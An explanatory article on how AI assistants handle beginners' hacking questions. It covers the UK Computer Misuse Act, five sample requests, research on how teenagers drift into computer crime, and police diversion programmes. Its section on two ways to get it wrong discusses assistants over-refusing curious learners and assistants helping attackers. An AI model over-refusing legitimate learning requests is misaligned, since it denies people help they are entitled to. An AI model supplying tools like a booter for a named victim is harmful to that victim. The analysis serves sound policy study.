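# How AI assistants should respond when curious beginners ask about hacking

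## The problem: the same question from a learner and an attacker

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about computer security. Some are professionals, but many are beginners, meaning people of any age with little security skill and no professional role in the field. Many of these beginners are teenagers who want to know how hackers get into things or whether they could do it themselves.

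An assistant can refuse such a question, answer part of it, send the person somewhere more suitable, or teach. It is not obvious which of these reduces harm most. A helpful reply might assist a crime or start someone on a career in security, while a refusal might prevent the crime or send a curious teenager to a criminal forum where somebody will answer. There is little direct evidence on whether refusals send people to such forums. Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on how young people get into computer crime, and applying it to assistants is an inference.

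A website owner who wants to close a security hole has to know how an intruder would reach it, and a common way to find out is to pay someone to try. This work is called penetration testing, and the tester uses much the same tools as an intruder, in much the same order. The difference is usually authorisation, the system owner's permission to test it. *Your future is at your fingertips*, a brochure from the National Crime Agency, which fights serious and organised crime in Britain, states that "Cyber tools and techniques can be used legally or illegally." The agency's companion brochure for teachers, *Hacking it legal*, describes curiosity about the weaknesses of devices and experiments with tools found online as "great skills to have", a few lines before warning that convicted offenders are often teenagers. A dual-use request is one whose answer could help someone defend or study a system,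 or attack it.

An assistant works mainly from the text it is given. It usually cannot check how old the person is, what they intend to do, who owns the system in question or whether the owner has agreed to a test. An attacker can claim to have permission as easily as a student can. The absence of such a claim is hardly more informative, since a beginner who has never heard of authorisation will not think to mention it.

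How much the wording gives away varies a good deal, as five requests from an imagined 15-year-old in England show:

- Request A: how does a denial-of-service attack work? (Such an attack floods a service or connection with traffic so that it stops working.)
- Request B: write me a program that knocks my friend's console offline.
- Request C: how do I check whether my school's website has weaknesses?
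- Request D: how can I practise on a machine built to be attacked?
- Request E: how do I write a cheat for an online game?

Only request B names both a victim and a harm. Request C names a real system but leaves open whether the school knows about it. A pupil who wants to change a grade could send the same request as one who wants to warn the head teacher.

### What the Computer Misuse Act forbids

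The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is the main British law on cyber-dependent crime, which is crime that a person can commit only with a computer. It contains five offences. The National Crime Agency wrote the examples below for Cyber Choices, its programme for steering people towards lawful uses of their skills.

| Section | What it forbids | Official example | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unauthorised access to programs or data | Logging in to a friend's account with a password you watched them type | 2 years |
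| 2 | Unauthorised access in order to commit a further, more serious offence | Buying things through a teacher's unattended tablet | 5 years |
| 3 | Unauthorised acts meant to impair a computer, or reckless about impairing it | Using a booter to knock a friend out of an online game | 10 years |
| 3ZA | Unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage, for instance to transport, health or the economy | Hacking a phone company so that some people cannot reach the police | 14 years, or life where the danger is to life, health or national security |
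| 3A | Making, supplying or obtaining tools for offences under sections 1, 3 or 3ZA | Downloading software to break into a friend's laptop, even before using it | 2 years |

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks to customers who need no skill of their own.

Whether hacking is a crime depends mostly on whether the access is "unauthorised". Under section 17 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, access is unauthorised when a person is not entitled to control access "of the kind in question" and has no consent from anyone who is. Consent to one kind of access therefore does not cover another. For example, a pupil whose login opens the homework page has no permission to open the staff files, even if the same login works there.

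State of mind also matters, in ways a beginner would probably not guess. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, which is guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, explains that section 1 applies only to someone who knows the access is unauthorised; carelessness is not enough. But the intruder need not have a bad purpose or be after any particular data, so a pupil who knowingly breaks into the school's system to report the flaw has still committed the offence. Under section 3, a person who knows an act is unauthorised need only be reckless about whether it will disrupt the computer, and a temporary disruption counts. The section also covers causing someone or something else to do the act, which includes paying a booter and, on a plain reading, telling an AI agent to send the traffic.

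Section 3A, on tools, comes closest to covering what an assistant produces. It applies to anyone who makes or obtains an "article", which includes any program or electronic data, intending to use it in an offence, and to anyone who supplies one believing it is likely to be used that way. Possession alone is not a crime, and a supplier who merely suspects misuse does not meet the test of belief. Because security professionals need many of the same tools, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to ask whether the maker developed the article solely for crime, whether legitimate users rely on it widely, and whether the supplier gave it to a vetted list of professionals or posted it openly. These questions concern a tool's history and audience, which a program that an assistant has just written for one anonymous user does not yet have.

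Courts do lock up teenagers for offences under the Act, although prosecutors weigh a suspect's age and maturity. The Crown Prosecution Service notes that under-18s can be over-represented among suspects. Its guidance cites *R v Mudd*, in which the offender wrote a denial-of-service program, used it and sold it to others between the ages of 16 and 18. The program accounted for 1.7 million attacks, and the Court of Appeal set the sentence at 21 months' detention. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reports the second conviction ever under section 3ZA. In July 2026 a London court sentenced two men, aged 19 and 20, to five and a half years each for an attack on Transport for London, the capital's public transport operator. One of them was 17 when police arrested him. The government also plans civil orders, expected in late 2027 or early 2028, that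 would let the authorities restrict what a suspect may do before any prosecution, and senior police want the orders to cover under-18s.

### Which of the five requests would be lawful

The Act mostly covers what people do rather than what they ask. It is lawful to ask Request A, how a denial-of-service attack works, and to answer it in general terms. If a reader obtained a written explanation intending to commit an attack, section 3A could in principle cover it as data in electronic form, but the offence would depend on that intention.

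Request B, the program to knock a friend offline, is the clear crime among the five. Running the program falls under section 3, and writing it for that purpose already falls under section 3A. It is still a crime if the two are friends or the attack is meant as a joke, and the National Crime Agency uses almost this case to warn gamers. The friend could perhaps consent to an attack on the console, but the flood would also cross the internet provider's equipment, and the friend cannot consent on the provider's behalf. The teenager could lawfully run a test between two machines that they control, disconnected from everyone else's network.

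Whether request C is lawful depends on permission. Anyone may view the school's public pages, but trying passwords or sending the site unusual input to see whether it exposes private information requires permission from whoever is responsible for the site. That may be the school's management or an outside company, and is unlikely to be a maths teacher. Some organisations give permission in advance through bug bounties, which pay people for reporting weaknesses. The National Crime Agency recommends these schemes to young people but warns that anyone who goes outside the published terms may commit a crime by accident.

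Request D, practice on a machine built to be attacked, is lawful because the learner has permission. Either the learner owns the machine or its operator set it up for this purpose, often as part of a capture-the-flag exercise (a legal security puzzle or contest). The permission holds only while the learner stays within the exercise and follows its rules. The learner may well download the same software as someone planning to break into a friend's laptop, but the law treats the two downloads differently because the two people intend to use it differently.

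Request E, the game cheat, is mostly a matter for the civil courts. Altering a single-player game on one's own device seldom concerns anybody. Online, cheating normally breaks the player's contract with the publisher, and selling cheats can lead to a lawsuit. In *Take-Two Interactive Software Inc & Anor v James & Ors*, the High Court judge Falk (2020) found two developers of Epsilon, a program that let players of *Grand Theft Auto V* generate weapons and virtual money, liable for inducing their customers to break the game's licence and for infringing copyright. One developer had been a minor when he accepted the licence, so she declined to rule against him without a trial on the claim that he had broken it himself, but his age made no difference to the other claims.

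The copyright question is less settled than it was then. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-159/23* (2024) held that the EU's software directive does not let a console maker prohibit software that merely changes values held temporarily in the console's memory. British law on software protection rests on that directive, so the law firm overview Lewis Silkin's *What are cheats and hacks?* (2025) calls the dispute highly relevant in the United Kingdom, though it notes that publishers keep other legal tools. The Computer Misuse Act applies when a cheat accesses the publisher's servers without consent or disrupts other players' machines. An assistant asked "how to write a cheat" would need to know which game it is for and whether it acts on the player's own device or on somebody else's system.

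The government has promised to change the law to give security researchers a legal defence, but this will probably not help the 15-year-old. Sources briefed on the plans told The Record in May 2026 (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*) that the defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems, would require researchers to stop as soon as they found a weakness, and would protect only British nationals with an accreditation that about 300 people hold.

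American law is looser on this point. The Record counts the United States among the countries with less restrictive rules for researchers, and in 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also applies to access without authorisation. The law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson lists it beside copyright and contract among the claims that game companies can bring against sellers of cheats. The Department's policy did not change the statute, so an American pupil who tests the school's website without permission still runs a risk.

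### Four kinds of reply

Request C is the hardest of the five to sort, which makes it a good one on which to compare replies. The distinctions are about what the person comes away with:

- A refusal declines the request and gives no substantial help. "I can't help with testing a website's security."
- A partial answer gives safe or general content and withholds the operational detail. "School websites tend to suffer from outdated software and weak passwords, but I won't go through how to test a live site for them."
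- Redirection points the person to a lawful way of meeting the same interest. "Ask whoever runs the site for written permission, and meanwhile try a free practice site that exists for people to attack."
- Mentoring is sustained teaching that builds skill together with lawful habits and goals. "Let's set up a small copy of a school site on your own computer, find its weak spots over the next few sessions, and then write to the school to ask whether you may look at the real one."

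Real replies mix these approaches. A refusal that ends with a link is partly redirection, and a single sentence can only begin mentoring. Another option is a plain, full answer. It suits requests A and D, but nobody should give one to request B.

### Two ways to get it wrong

If the assistant answers request C with every step, and the person asking has a grudge against the school, the assistant has helped someone do harm. For real damage to follow, the person must have intended harm or been reckless, gone through with it, and got something from the assistant that they could not easily have found elsewhere. Researchers call this last factor uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the assistant than with the other means available.

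When an assistant refuses a question from someone who was only curious, it over-refuses, meaning that it turns down a request that deserved an answer. Often the result may be no more than a wasted minute and some irritation. Over-refusal becomes serious if the learner instead asks in, say, a chat group where the person who explains website weaknesses also sells stolen accounts, and picks up the group's habits along with its techniques. This harm also depends on several steps. The learner has to keep looking, end up among offenders even though textbooks and hobby forums are available, and be changed by the contact.

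Helping an attacker is also easier to detect afterwards than turning away a learner. An attack leaves a victim, and sometimes a chat log that investigators can read. When a learner gives up on the assistant and goes elsewhere, the company's records show only that the conversation ended.

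## How curiosity turns into computer crime

Turning a learner away does serious harm only if a curious person with no criminal plans can gradually become an offender. The sociologist David Matza argued in *Delinquency and Drift* (1964) that most young offenders start offending in roughly this way, and some criminologists who study hacking have built on his account.

### Drift and the excuses that allow it

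Matza proposed that delinquents drift between lawful and unlawful behaviour without committing themselves to either. Many of his contemporaries thought instead that delinquents belonged to a subculture with its own values, in which stealing or fighting was the right thing to do. Matza objected that this theory predicted far more crime than there was. Delinquents obey the law most of the time, often feel guilty when they break it, and mostly stop as they grow up. Drift only makes an offence possible. For one to happen, the young person also has to discover that the act is within their power and that they can live with the risk of getting caught.

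Because drifters still accept most of the rules, they need a way to break one without thinking badly of themselves. Matza and his colleague Gresham Sykes had described five such "techniques of neutralisation" in 1957. Offenders may deny responsibility ("I had no choice"), deny that anyone was hurt, or deny that the person they hurt was a victim ("he had it coming"). They may also condemn the people who condemn them, or appeal to a higher loyalty, such as a duty to friends.

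Hackers have their own excuses for their crimes. *Pathways to Criminal Hacking* (2024) reports interviews with ten men who had committed computer crimes, some of whom still did. One, who sent bulk spam, did not feel he had ever really targeted anyone, and thought that banks and insurers "legally rip and rob everyone all day". Another blamed his victims for his break-ins, citing "poor programming practices and lazy security". He had blackmailed people online, but said he could not even have stolen from a shop.

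Interviews like these cannot confirm Matza's theory because they cannot show that the excuse came before the crime. Someone who explains himself years later may be recalling the thought that allowed him to act, or one he found afterwards to feel better about it.

### Digital drift

In 2015 the criminologists Andrew Goldsmith and Russell Brewer applied Matza's theory of drift to the internet and called the result "digital drift". Brewer, Cale and colleagues (2018) set out the reasoning in *Young People, the Internet, and Emerging Pathways into Criminality*. A teenager in Matza's day usually needed delinquent friends nearby. Online, someone can learn from a post written years earlier without giving a name, joining anything or ever coming back. Search results, links and recommendations also lead people to things they had never thought of looking for. Brewer and colleagues included early voice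 assistants, such as Siri and Google Assistant, among the systems that may steer users like this. The contacts people make this way are often fleeting, so it is easy to drift out as well as in.

The same team tried the idea on 43 pupils aged 13 and 14 at a school in a wealthy part of a large Australian city. In June 2016 the pupils answered questions about 12 kinds of "delinquent encounter" online. Some were things a pupil might do, such as accessing another person's device without permission, and others were things a pupil might only see, such as discriminatory posts. About half (49%) reported at least one kind, most often illegal downloading (30%). Four pupils had accessed someone else's device. A typical session lasted five minutes or less, though for those four it lasted between 6 and 15 minutes. Brewer and colleagues called the behaviour episodic and "for the most part trifling".

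Pupils who liked taking risks reported a wider variety of encounters, as did those who had stolen, fought, damaged property or used drugs offline. The correlations were moderate, at about 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match. Technical skill was unrelated to any of the encounters, but four cases of unauthorised access are too few to reveal a link between skill and hacking. The pupils also answered only once, at an age when most people who will ever commit a computer crime may not have started. If the result held in a larger sample, it would reassure anyone wondering whether to teach security to teenagers.

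### The usual path

The National Crime Agency has twice described how young people in Britain get into cyber-dependent crime. *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017) drew on intelligence, academic studies and conversations with offenders, though the agency warned that the number of conversations was small. *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022) reviewed police work with young offenders and reports from academia and industry, and concluded that the main routes and motives had hardly changed. In the 2022 report, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 75%, and "realistic possibility" means 40% to 50%.

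The path usually begins with an interest in technology and then in games. Loggen, Moneva and Leukfeldt's 2024 review of 86 documents on hacking, malware and denial-of-service attacks found this sequence, followed by learning from peers who already hack. Nine of the ten men in *Pathways to Criminal Hacking* were interested in computers before they were 12, and most went on to modify games or write cheats for them. According to the BBC's *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'*, the 2017 assessment found that many offenders had started on websites about cheating or "modding" (altering or adding to a game).

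Children who get into hacking are often victims first. An opponent knocks them out of an online game with a denial-of-service attack, and they want to know how it worked. They research the tools, try them, and sometimes use them on others, for revenge or to win. Some of these children are still at primary school. Among secondary pupils, the trigger may be a stolen gaming or social media account, often taken by somebody they know.

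Players tend to hear about booters on gaming forums, where people discuss them as an ordinary part of play. Young offenders then frequently learn to use the tools from video sites, before they have any contact with hacking forums. Sellers advertise booters on the open web as legal testing tools, so a buyer may not know there is a rule to make excuses for breaking. It is unclear how many buyers don't know, because the agency's text describes them in different places as "some", "most" and "a minority" of the gamers who use booters. An assistant that mentions the law would be telling these children something new, although those who already have an excuse have probably heard it before.

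The order of events also suggests what might happen when an assistant refuses to explain a booter. If a beginner's first lesson usually comes from a video, the child will most likely watch a tutorial instead, and turn to a criminal forum only later, if at all. The tutorial teaches the technique without putting the child in contact with offenders, but usually nobody there mentions permission either. This is an inference, since the agency was not asking about assistants.

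Some young people want more than a booter can offer. The agency thinks modding probably helps them get started, because someone who has learned to code for a game can use that skill to build or adapt criminal tools. Network intrusion cases were also common. Many of these offenders had broken through school or parental controls, or had attacked their own school to test their abilities. Request C, from the pupil who wants to check the school's website for weaknesses, therefore resembles something real offenders did. However, pupils who asked for permission first are unlikely to appear in the agency's files.

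At about this stage, players find hacking forums, many of which are on the same websites as gaming forums. There, people who know how to use a booter on an opponent learn that they could aim it at harder targets, and more experienced members teach them new methods. All ten men in *Pathways to Criminal Hacking* ended up in online groups or forums while looking for information. One described an exchange in which "the more you gave, the more you got back", and another said people could buy a particular lesson but risked being scammed. The most sophisticated forums are in Russian, which keeps most British teenagers out.

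Most forums also give members a reputation score based on their skill and conduct, which can matter a great deal to someone who has little status elsewhere. A man whom other children had bullied for years recalled that online he felt "like the magician that could go in and out". The agency considers recognition and a sense of belonging likely to be key reasons why people move on to worse offences, particularly people who feel isolated offline. *Pathways to Criminal Hacking* cites an earlier Dutch study of adolescents against this view. The study found that young people who commit cyber-dependent crimes do not choose their friends for shared delinquency. Both could be true if the friendships come first and the offending then spreads among friends, but it remains unclear how much those friends contribute to the offending.

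Hackers who turn to crime tend to start making money from hacking only later. One of the ten broke into accounts for friends and relatives for free until a grateful customer insisted on paying. Another reported security holes to the companies concerned, but they mostly ignored him, and he then began to sell what he had found. *Why do young people start and continue with ethical hacking?* (2023) describes young people who had also usually become interested in hacking early, and recognition from system owners was important in keeping them within the law. A pupil who reports a security hole in the school's website and gets no answer could still go on to hack lawfully or turn to crime.

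### Two routes, and where an assistant would come in

This path is a composite, and few people follow all of it. Leukfeldt and colleagues interviewed 22 criminal hackers from the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Police had caught 15 of them, and the other seven described themselves as criminal hackers. In the two main routes the study found, young people either met deviant peers through gaming communities or taught themselves in relative isolation, using YouTube, Google and forums. Curiosity came first in both. The interviewees tried out what they had just learned, and the line between legal and illegal blurred as they experimented. Parental oversight, ideas about ethics and encouragement from peers seemed to influence how far they went.

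*Pathways to Criminal Hacking* supports much of this, but its sample calls for caution. The lead researcher recruited participants at hacker conferences, through police and security contacts, and mainly on hacking forums, after posting there for several months to win trust, so it is unsurprising that everyone in the study had used forums. Most of the ten participants were interviewed anonymously and in writing, which probably made them franker but also made their stories harder to check. All were men aged 18 to 55. Most had seen or suffered violence as children, and all reported having had anxiety at some point, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether these experiences had anything to do with hacking. Such interviews are better evidence of how offending felt and the order of events than of what caused it.

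Most of the events the men described happened before AI assistants were in common use, so applying the two routes to assistants is fairly well-informed guesswork. On the gaming route, friends supply the motive, the tool and the audience. A 15-year-old who sends request B, for a program to knock a friend's console offline, probably knows somebody who can name a booter. Refusing is still right, but it does little to keep the tool from a teenager in that position. The assistant also cannot offer the admiration of other teenagers, as the group does. Some teenagers do not know that the attack is a crime, and telling them so might do more good than refusing alone.

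An assistant could matter more on the solitary route, because it would replace searching and reading. One of the ten men liked the internet because "some questions you don't ask your parents and your parents don't know". Several others valued it as a place to ask things without being judged. People now ask assistants the same kind of question. When a teenager learns alone, an assistant may be the only one that could bring up permission before the teenager experiments on somebody else's computer.

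Leukfeldt told The Hague, a website about the Dutch city, that Google works like a library that answers a question by sending the reader elsewhere, for instance to a hacker forum. He said young people get deeper into the criminal world step by step in this way. An assistant that gives the explanation itself could make that search unnecessary for the learner. It could also save a would-be offender the effort of finding a willing teacher, or help someone to a first success that they then go to a forum to show off. The interviews provide no basis for weighing these possibilities against one another.

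### How many try it, and how many carry on

Surveys give very different figures for how many young people have hacked, largely because their questions differ. The Millennium Cohort Study, which follows a group of British children as they grow up, surveyed about 11,000 of them at age 14. According to SiliconANGLE's *UK study finds that hacking is more popular among teens than sex* (2018), 5% had hacked or tried to hack a computer in the past year, and the NZ Herald reported that just under 1% had sent a virus. *Intention to hack?* analyses a 2021 survey of 3,985 people aged 16 to 19 in nine European countries, of whom about one in six had hacked. The highest figure, one in five, comes from the National Crime Agency's *One in five children found to engage in illegal activity online* (2024), which covers British children aged 10 to 16.

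| Survey | Age | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Cohort Study | 14 | Hacked or tried to hack in the past year | 5% |
| Brewer and colleagues | 13–14 | Accessed another person's device without permission | 9% (4 of 43) |
| *Intention to hack?* | 16–19 | Had engaged in hacking | 16% |
| National Crime Agency | 10–16 | Behaviour that violates the Computer Misuse Act | 20% |

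The agency's announcement gives neither the number of children nor the questions they answered, so it is hard to know what the 20% did. Its examples of low-level offending include downloading software to get into someone else's device, which most people would call hacking, but also buying something with the card details saved on another person's account. A ten-year-old who buys a costume for a game character on a parent's account without asking would therefore count. The agency has good reason to warn parents about such things, but the figure does not show that one child in five breaks into computers.

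Far fewer seem to make a habit of it. In the European survey, about 2% hacked often or very often, or roughly one in eight of those who had hacked at all. Of 67 young people involved in denial-of-service incidents examined for the agency's 2022 assessment, eight (12%) went on to more serious computer offences. The agency says most young people who commit minor offences stop, either after contact with the police or after leaving the social circle that encouraged them. The similarity between the two proportions is a coincidence, since one measures how often people hack and the other whether they move on to more serious offences. The 67 had also already come to the authorities' attention, which may have stopped some of them, and others may have continued undetected.

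Predicting who will carry on is difficult. Loggen and colleagues identified 27 risk factors for starting that were consistent across the literature. The most significant were being young, being male, having low self-control, having deviant peers and using the internet frequently. Three of these, being young, being male and using the internet frequently, also describe a great many harmless boys. *Pathways to Criminal Hacking* summarises a survey of 18,985 young people in eight countries, larger than most in this field, which found that low self-control raised the likelihood of hacking in every country, by between 37% and 86%. However, in the small Australian sample, a taste for risk was associated with most kinds of online delinquency but not with hacking, and Brewer and colleagues suggest that serious computer crime may require more self-control rather than less. People who guess a classmate's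 password on impulse are probably different from those who work for weeks on a difficult intrusion.

Children may be starting to offend at a younger age. The agency rates it a realistic possibility that the average age has dropped since 2017 and that most young offenders in Britain first offend between 13 and 17, and it mentions a handful of reports about children as young as ten. It also found that about 17% of the people referred to it or to the police between 2017 and 2020 had an autism diagnosis or described themselves as having autistic traits, compared with a diagnosis rate of 1% to 2% in the population. The comparison exaggerates the difference because only the first figure includes people who described themselves as having autistic traits. The agency does not regard it as proof of a link, and considers it a realistic possibility that support after a diagnosis keeps many autistic young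 people out of trouble.

### Is gaming a gateway?

Studies that begin with offenders cannot show that games lead to crime, even if nearly every offender played and cheated at games. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 teenagers play online games, and that ten of the 1,000 become serious hackers, nine of them gamers. A researcher who interviewed only the ten hackers would find that 90% of them played games. The study would leave out the other 691 gamers, who may also have cheated but never broke into anything.

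Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in 2019 that 72% of children aged 12 to 15 played games online, so a history of gaming hardly distinguishes one teenager from another. Women and girls make up about 40% of British gamers but less than 1% of the people referred to the agency's prevention programme. If gaming alone led people into computer crime, many more of them would probably be referred. The agency suspects that hostile gaming forums keep many girls away, which would make the forums and the people on them more important than the games. It also says that the vast majority of gamers never move on to computer crime.

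Gaming does seem to be associated with computer crime. In the agency's 2024 survey, 25% of gamers had broken the Computer Misuse Act, against 20% of all children surveyed. If about 70% of the children were gamers, which is a guess based on Ofcom's figures, the rate among the rest would be roughly 8%, or a third of the gamers' rate. But only players are likely to commit some of the offences, such as buying items in a game without permission. Gamers may also be more often male and spend more time online, both of which predict hacking anyway.

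*The Slippery Slope* (Cho, Lusthaus and Flechais, 2023) revisits interviews with 70 adults who had experience of game cheating, including 14 developers of cheat software and 19 moderators of cheating communities, and compares the findings with the literature on computer crime. Game cheating and computer crime did overlap. One man had run a server for cheats on money from a platform known for selling denial-of-service attacks, which credit card fraud had funded. Another had learned to program entirely from cheating communities and received job offers as a result. Elsewhere, some cheat developers had gone to work for game companies, catching other cheats. Cho and colleagues concluded that involvement in crime develops sporadically and depends on circumstances, whereas the agency had drawn a fairly straight line from games to offending.

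The interviewers asked about cheating rather than crime and found most of their participants through Reddit forums, so people who had moved on to serious offending might not have taken part, or might not have mentioned it. A proper test would follow a large group of children for years, record which of them play, cheat and hack, and see who moves from one to another. Brewer and colleagues began a larger study of this kind in Australian secondary schools after their survey of 43 pupils.

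Until such results settle the matter, an assistant that receives request E, for help with a game cheat, has little reason to treat the person as a future criminal. The person belongs to a large group in which a few people become offenders, and may be able to easily find a forum where they could meet some. The request also suggests that they enjoy taking software apart, which is how many security professionals started.

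## How young offenders stop, and what diversion programmes achieve

Criminologists use the term "desistance" for the process by which a person stops offending, which often includes relapses. A teenager might give up denial-of-service attacks in spring, launch one more in summer after a bad defeat, and then lose interest. Much of desistance comes with age. Bada, Hutchings and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention*, put the usual peak of offending at about 15 to 19, with a drop in the early twenties. Education, a job, stable relationships and hope also help. So does a change of identity, as when someone who used to break into systems starts to think of themselves as a security tester. Most of the research on these factors concerns street crime.

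Some young hackers also stop because they learn the consequences of what they have been doing. One person the police had warned told Bada and colleagues that they stopped after learning that attacks could cost companies "millions". Of the 16 people who explained why they had stopped or cut down, three credited the police directly and seven gave reasons they could have learned from a police warning, such as the law or the harm to victims. The remaining six gave other reasons, usually growing up, though one said they were too lazy.

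In theory, punishment deters people best when it is certain, swift and severe. *Interventions for cyber offenders* (van 't Zand, Matthijsse and colleagues, 2021) explains that punishment for computer crime rarely meets these conditions. Offenders do not expect to get caught, investigations can take years, and courts often impose much lighter sentences than prosecutors ask for. Prison may also introduce a young hacker to professional criminals. Some criminologists therefore argue that officials should concentrate on supporting a change that the offender has to begin.

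### Cyber Choices: a letter, a visit, a workshop

Britain's Cyber Choices programme combines warnings with support. According to the National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026), which uses the programme's older name, a local police force or regional organised crime unit refers a person to the agency's national team. Officers assess the person's risks and draw up an individual plan, using a shared database of charities, courses and online resources. Many cases arrive in batches after police shut down a criminal service and trace its customers. Bada and colleagues later invited 182 people to a survey, 137 of whom came from two operations against customers of one booter, Webstresser.

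The mildest step is a "cease and desist" letter, which tells the person to stop a particular activity and warns of prosecution. Officers may bring the letter to the person's home, where they discuss the suspected activity and the law, suggest lawful uses for the person's skills, and mention that a court could imprison the person or take away their equipment or internet access.

The agency and regional police also run full-day workshops with security companies. Attendance is voluntary, and young participants must bring a parent or guardian. Speakers cover the law, training and jobs. *Inside the boot camp reforming teenage hackers* describes one such event, where the parents heard from Callum Vickers, a penetration tester who had once received a cease and desist letter. A speaker like this shows the teenagers somebody they could become. But Vickers had changed course several months before the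 police arrived, according to the article. If the agency counted everyone like him as a success, it would be taking credit for changes that had already happened.

### Hack_Right: a placement in a company

The Dutch police and prosecution service developed Hack_Right for people who have already committed a cyber-dependent crime. Computer Weekly describes a case of the kind prosecutors find difficult, in which police arrested "a kid" who had broken into a large service provider to watch free films. With a little more probing, the intruder could have taken down much of the country's telephone and internet traffic.

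The Dutch justice minister set out the entry conditions in written answers to the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament. Participants must have been between 12 and 24 when they offended, though officials can make exceptions up to 30. They must admit at least part of what they did, have no earlier conviction for computer crime, have an affinity with computing and want to take part. A short version of the programme can replace prosecution for minors, and a longer one can be part of a community sentence or a condition of probation.

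Participants go to a company or another organisation, where they learn about ethical hacking, complete technical assignments and reflect on their offence. Those who broke into systems to prove their ability can do the assignments to prove it lawfully to people who can judge it.

Researchers have examined how officials designed and ran Hack_Right, but not whether it reduces reoffending. They studied 14 pilots and conducted 28 interviews with developers, referrers, staff and participants, according to The Hague University of Applied Sciences' summary, *Hack_Right*. The programme's content varied between participants. Staff were generally satisfied with the pilots, while participants tended to be more critical. In *An alternative intervention for juvenile hackers*, the journal article on the evaluation, Schiks, van 't Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt (2024) concluded that the programme needed a firmer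 theoretical basis and more consistent delivery. They also found that the scientific basis for linking particular risk factors to computer offenders was fragile, which makes it hard to know what a programme should try to change.

By April 2022 only 25 cases had finished, and the minister had no figures on how often people who launch denial-of-service attacks reoffend. Even with those figures, 25 cases would be too few to show much. If three participants would normally have reoffended and only one did, luck could easily explain the difference. The entry conditions also make success more likely, because a teenager who confesses and volunteers may already have decided to stop.

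### What 23 recipients in Britain reported

In early 2020 the National Crime Agency forwarded a survey invitation from Bada and colleagues to 182 people who had received a letter, visit or workshop. Each envelope contained a foam puzzle cube with part of the code for claiming a free T-shirt. Twenty-three people (12.7%) completed the anonymous survey.

Sixteen of them had got into the activity through their own research, ten through friends they met playing games, and only one through a friend from offline life. They could choose more than one answer. Thirteen had done it for fun, 12 for the challenge and two for money.

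The respondents reported far less offending after the police contacted them. Bada and colleagues scored how often each person engaged in 14 kinds of activity, from 0 for never to 4 for daily, and added up the scores. The average total fell from 10.8 to 0.5 among those who attended a workshop, and from 2.6 to 0.6 among the rest. Of the 20 people who described their later behaviour, 14 reported no harmful activity, and nobody reported more than before.

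It is hard to say how much of this fall the police caused. Some respondents had stopped offending before they heard from the police, and others were growing out of it. People who were still offending also had good reason to ignore a survey that reached them through the National Crime Agency. The response rate was lowest, at 7% to 10%, among the booter customers.

Workshop attenders did no better afterwards than the others. The p-value was 0.963, meaning that if workshops made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 96% of the time. However, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Both groups' offending scores ended up close to zero, which left little room for attenders to do better. Ten of the 12 attenders had also received a police visit, and officers decided whom to invite partly by how serious they thought the offending was. Attenders had a higher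 starting score, mainly because one person reported a great deal of offending.

Bada and colleagues also asked what the recipients had believed about the law before the police contacted them:

| Activity | Always illegal | Sometimes illegal | Never illegal | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using stolen credit cards | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Getting into protected computer systems | 19 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
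| Denial-of-service attacks | 14 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Possessing malicious software | 13 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Game cheating | 7 | 5 | 9 | 2 |

Denial-of-service attacks were the most common reason for police contact, but 14 of the 23 said they had already thought such attacks were always illegal, so telling them the law on that point would have been news to at most nine. The respondents were less sure about tools. British law on tools depends largely on intention, so the two people who answered "sometimes" about malicious software were closest to the truth. All these answers rely on memory, and the police had explained the law to most of the respondents before they answered.

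Thirteen of 22 respondents had known little or nothing about the Computer Misuse Act, and eight had known little or nothing about legal and ethical ways to use their skills. All ten workshop attendees who answered the question felt fairly or very familiar with the Act afterwards, as did 16 of the 20 respondents who answered it about a police visit.

The researchers thought participants seemed to value the chance to talk about their situation, advice on developing their skills lawfully, information about careers, and the informal approach, but the study includes no count of how many people valued each. Some participants followed up on the advice. Two workshop attenders had since entered capture-the-flag events, one had started an apprenticeship, one had a full-time job and one had taken online security training. Of the 19 recipients who answered, 18 felt that the police officers had listened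 to them, and all were satisfied with how the officers had treated them.

Fear of the consequences did not seem to explain who stopped. People who thought the police would probably catch them, or that the punishment would be severe, reported no less offending afterwards than the others. One respondent blamed getting caught on a "very amateur" method and still believed there were many ways to stay anonymous. With so few respondents, Bada and colleagues could have missed a moderate link between fear and offending, and they recommended that the agency run a randomised trial.

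### Six later computer offences among 1,041 people

The National Crime Agency published a much larger study in January 2026. It matched 1,041 people referred between December 2017 and April 2025 against national police records up to September 2025. Of these, 842 were under 18 at referral, including a few under ten. After referral, six of the 1,041 (0.58%) had a proven offence under the Computer Misuse Act, and 144 (13.8%) had a proven offence of any kind.

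These numbers are low, and the agency describes the rate of computer offences as about half its benchmark. That benchmark is the 1.14% of young people in the Millennium Cohort Study who reported persistent computer offending between the ages of 14 and 17. The agency is therefore comparing offences the authorities could prove with offences teenagers admitted in a survey. If only one in 20 people who committed another computer offence had it on their record, six proven cases would imply about 120 reoffenders, or roughly 12% of the group. The real detection rate is unknown, so the figures cannot show whether participants reoffended more or less than other teenagers.

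The agency calls the benchmark conservative because people known to the police usually reoffend more than the general population. That is reasonable, but it does not make up for the difference in measurement. The gap could also be due to chance, because the agency's 95% confidence interval for the rate of proven computer offences, 0.3% to 1.3%, includes the benchmark.

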